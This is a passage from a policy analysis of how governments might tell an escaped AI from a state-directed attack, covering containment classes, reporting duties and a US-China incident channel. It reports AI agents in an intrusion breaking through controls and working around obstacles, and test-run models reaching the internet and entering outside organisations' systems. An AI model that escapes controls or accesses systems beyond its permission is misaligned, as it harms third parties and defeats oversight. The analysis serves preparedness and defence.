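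A high level also wouldn't show that an attack was undirected. An AI agent that a state had ordered to break into networks would deceive people and acquire resources too. The levels are better suited to deciding how seriously to take loss of control in general, and so to setting its prior probability before an attack.

Gruetzemacher's framework is the most specific about what to do, with three classes of containment. Class 0 disrupts at most a single data centre. Class 1 restricts networks and computing power more widely. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power, accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. But he leaves out detection, verification and geopolitics because he thinks a response should work even if detection and verification work poorly.

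That is true of Class 0, where the measures are mild enough to take on suspicion, but it is doubtful for the higher classes. Officials have to know whether they face an accident or an adversary to choose between circuit breakers and escalation, and Gruetzemacher himself requires extremely confident verification for Class 2. The two can be hard to tell apart. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents broke through controls and worked around obstacles, as an adversary would, yet IST judged that they were concentrating on their task and had no wider aim. And if a state was behind an attack but officials responded as if they faced a runaway AI, they could shut down their own economy and so help the attacker.

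In the European exercises, fifteen to twenty officials in each country played cabinet members whose government had funded and promoted the AI model causing the trouble. Acting against its developer therefore meant admitting a failure of government. The officials also had no independent way to assess the model, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. In the second turn, a rival model appeared that anyone could download, and the government lost what influence it had over the developer.

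Officials in those exercises disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. This resembles the choice between containing and cooperating, but the attackers were criminals, so no participant had to consider sharing intelligence with the government that might have ordered the attack. None of these four proposals gives a cabinet a rule for choosing a response while a state and an undirected AI are both serious suspects. The government could use Somani and colleagues' procedures and Gruetzemacher's milder measures for the early rows of the trigger plan, but it would have to write the later rows itself.

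### Duties to report incidents

A developer's records may be the quickest way to identify an escaped AI, so it matters whether developers have to report an escape. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, describe two sets of rules that cover loss of control. California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce. In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed national safety standards and reporting of serious failures, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026).

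Stix and colleagues warn that because loss of control has no agreed definition, people could raise the alarm over minor events and miss early signs of serious ones. They propose three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" is relatively easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is very harmful but containable, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. A duty that began only at the second degree would start too late for attribution, since a small escape from a test may be the first evidence of who is behind a larger attack.

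A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, however strict its duty to report. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. According to IST, the company found six in which its models had reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three outside organisations, the earliest in April. Under a reporting deadline that started at discovery, those organisations would have heard nothing for months. It would help more to require a developer to search its records within hours whenever a government sends it stolen credentials or server addresses from an attack, and to report the result.

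IST also notes that the summer's disclosures varied in detail and asks what a standard form should contain. To help a cabinet, the form would need to include the times the system acted, the accounts and addresses it used, and the instructions people had given it.

### The US-China channel

National reporting rules don't cover another government's systems, so a victim needs a way to ask that government about an attack. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed, mainly because of how the governments had staffed it.

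The two countries started again in September 2026 with a dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House announced. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

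A cabinet planning for an attack this winter should not count on the alert line that the US and China agreed to build, because there appears to be no public report, as of early December 2026, that it is operating. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) relayed Bessent's description of a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements left out who would staff the line and what would follow an alert.

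Staffing needs particular attention because the talks grew out of trade negotiations. A victim would need to reach people who can check networks at night and have the authority to share what they find. The governments could test the line with routine messages and agree on a format for lists of infected machines. They could also decide what counts as a serious incident, though a clear threshold would have a dangerous side effect.

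Suppose the other state either ordered an attack or lost control of its own AI, and the two are equally likely at first. Assume it would falsely report an escape after 5 percent of the attacks it ordered. If there is no agreed threshold for reporting and it would report only 20 percent of real escapes, silence raises the probability that it ordered the attack to 54 percent. If an agreement raises reporting to 80 percent, silence raises that probability to 83 percent, well above the original threshold for retaliation. These figures are illustrative, and the 80 percent assumes that the state knows what its systems are doing, which OpenAI did not in July 2026. The agreement should therefore let a state answer that it is still checking, and require it to search for specific evidence the victim sends.
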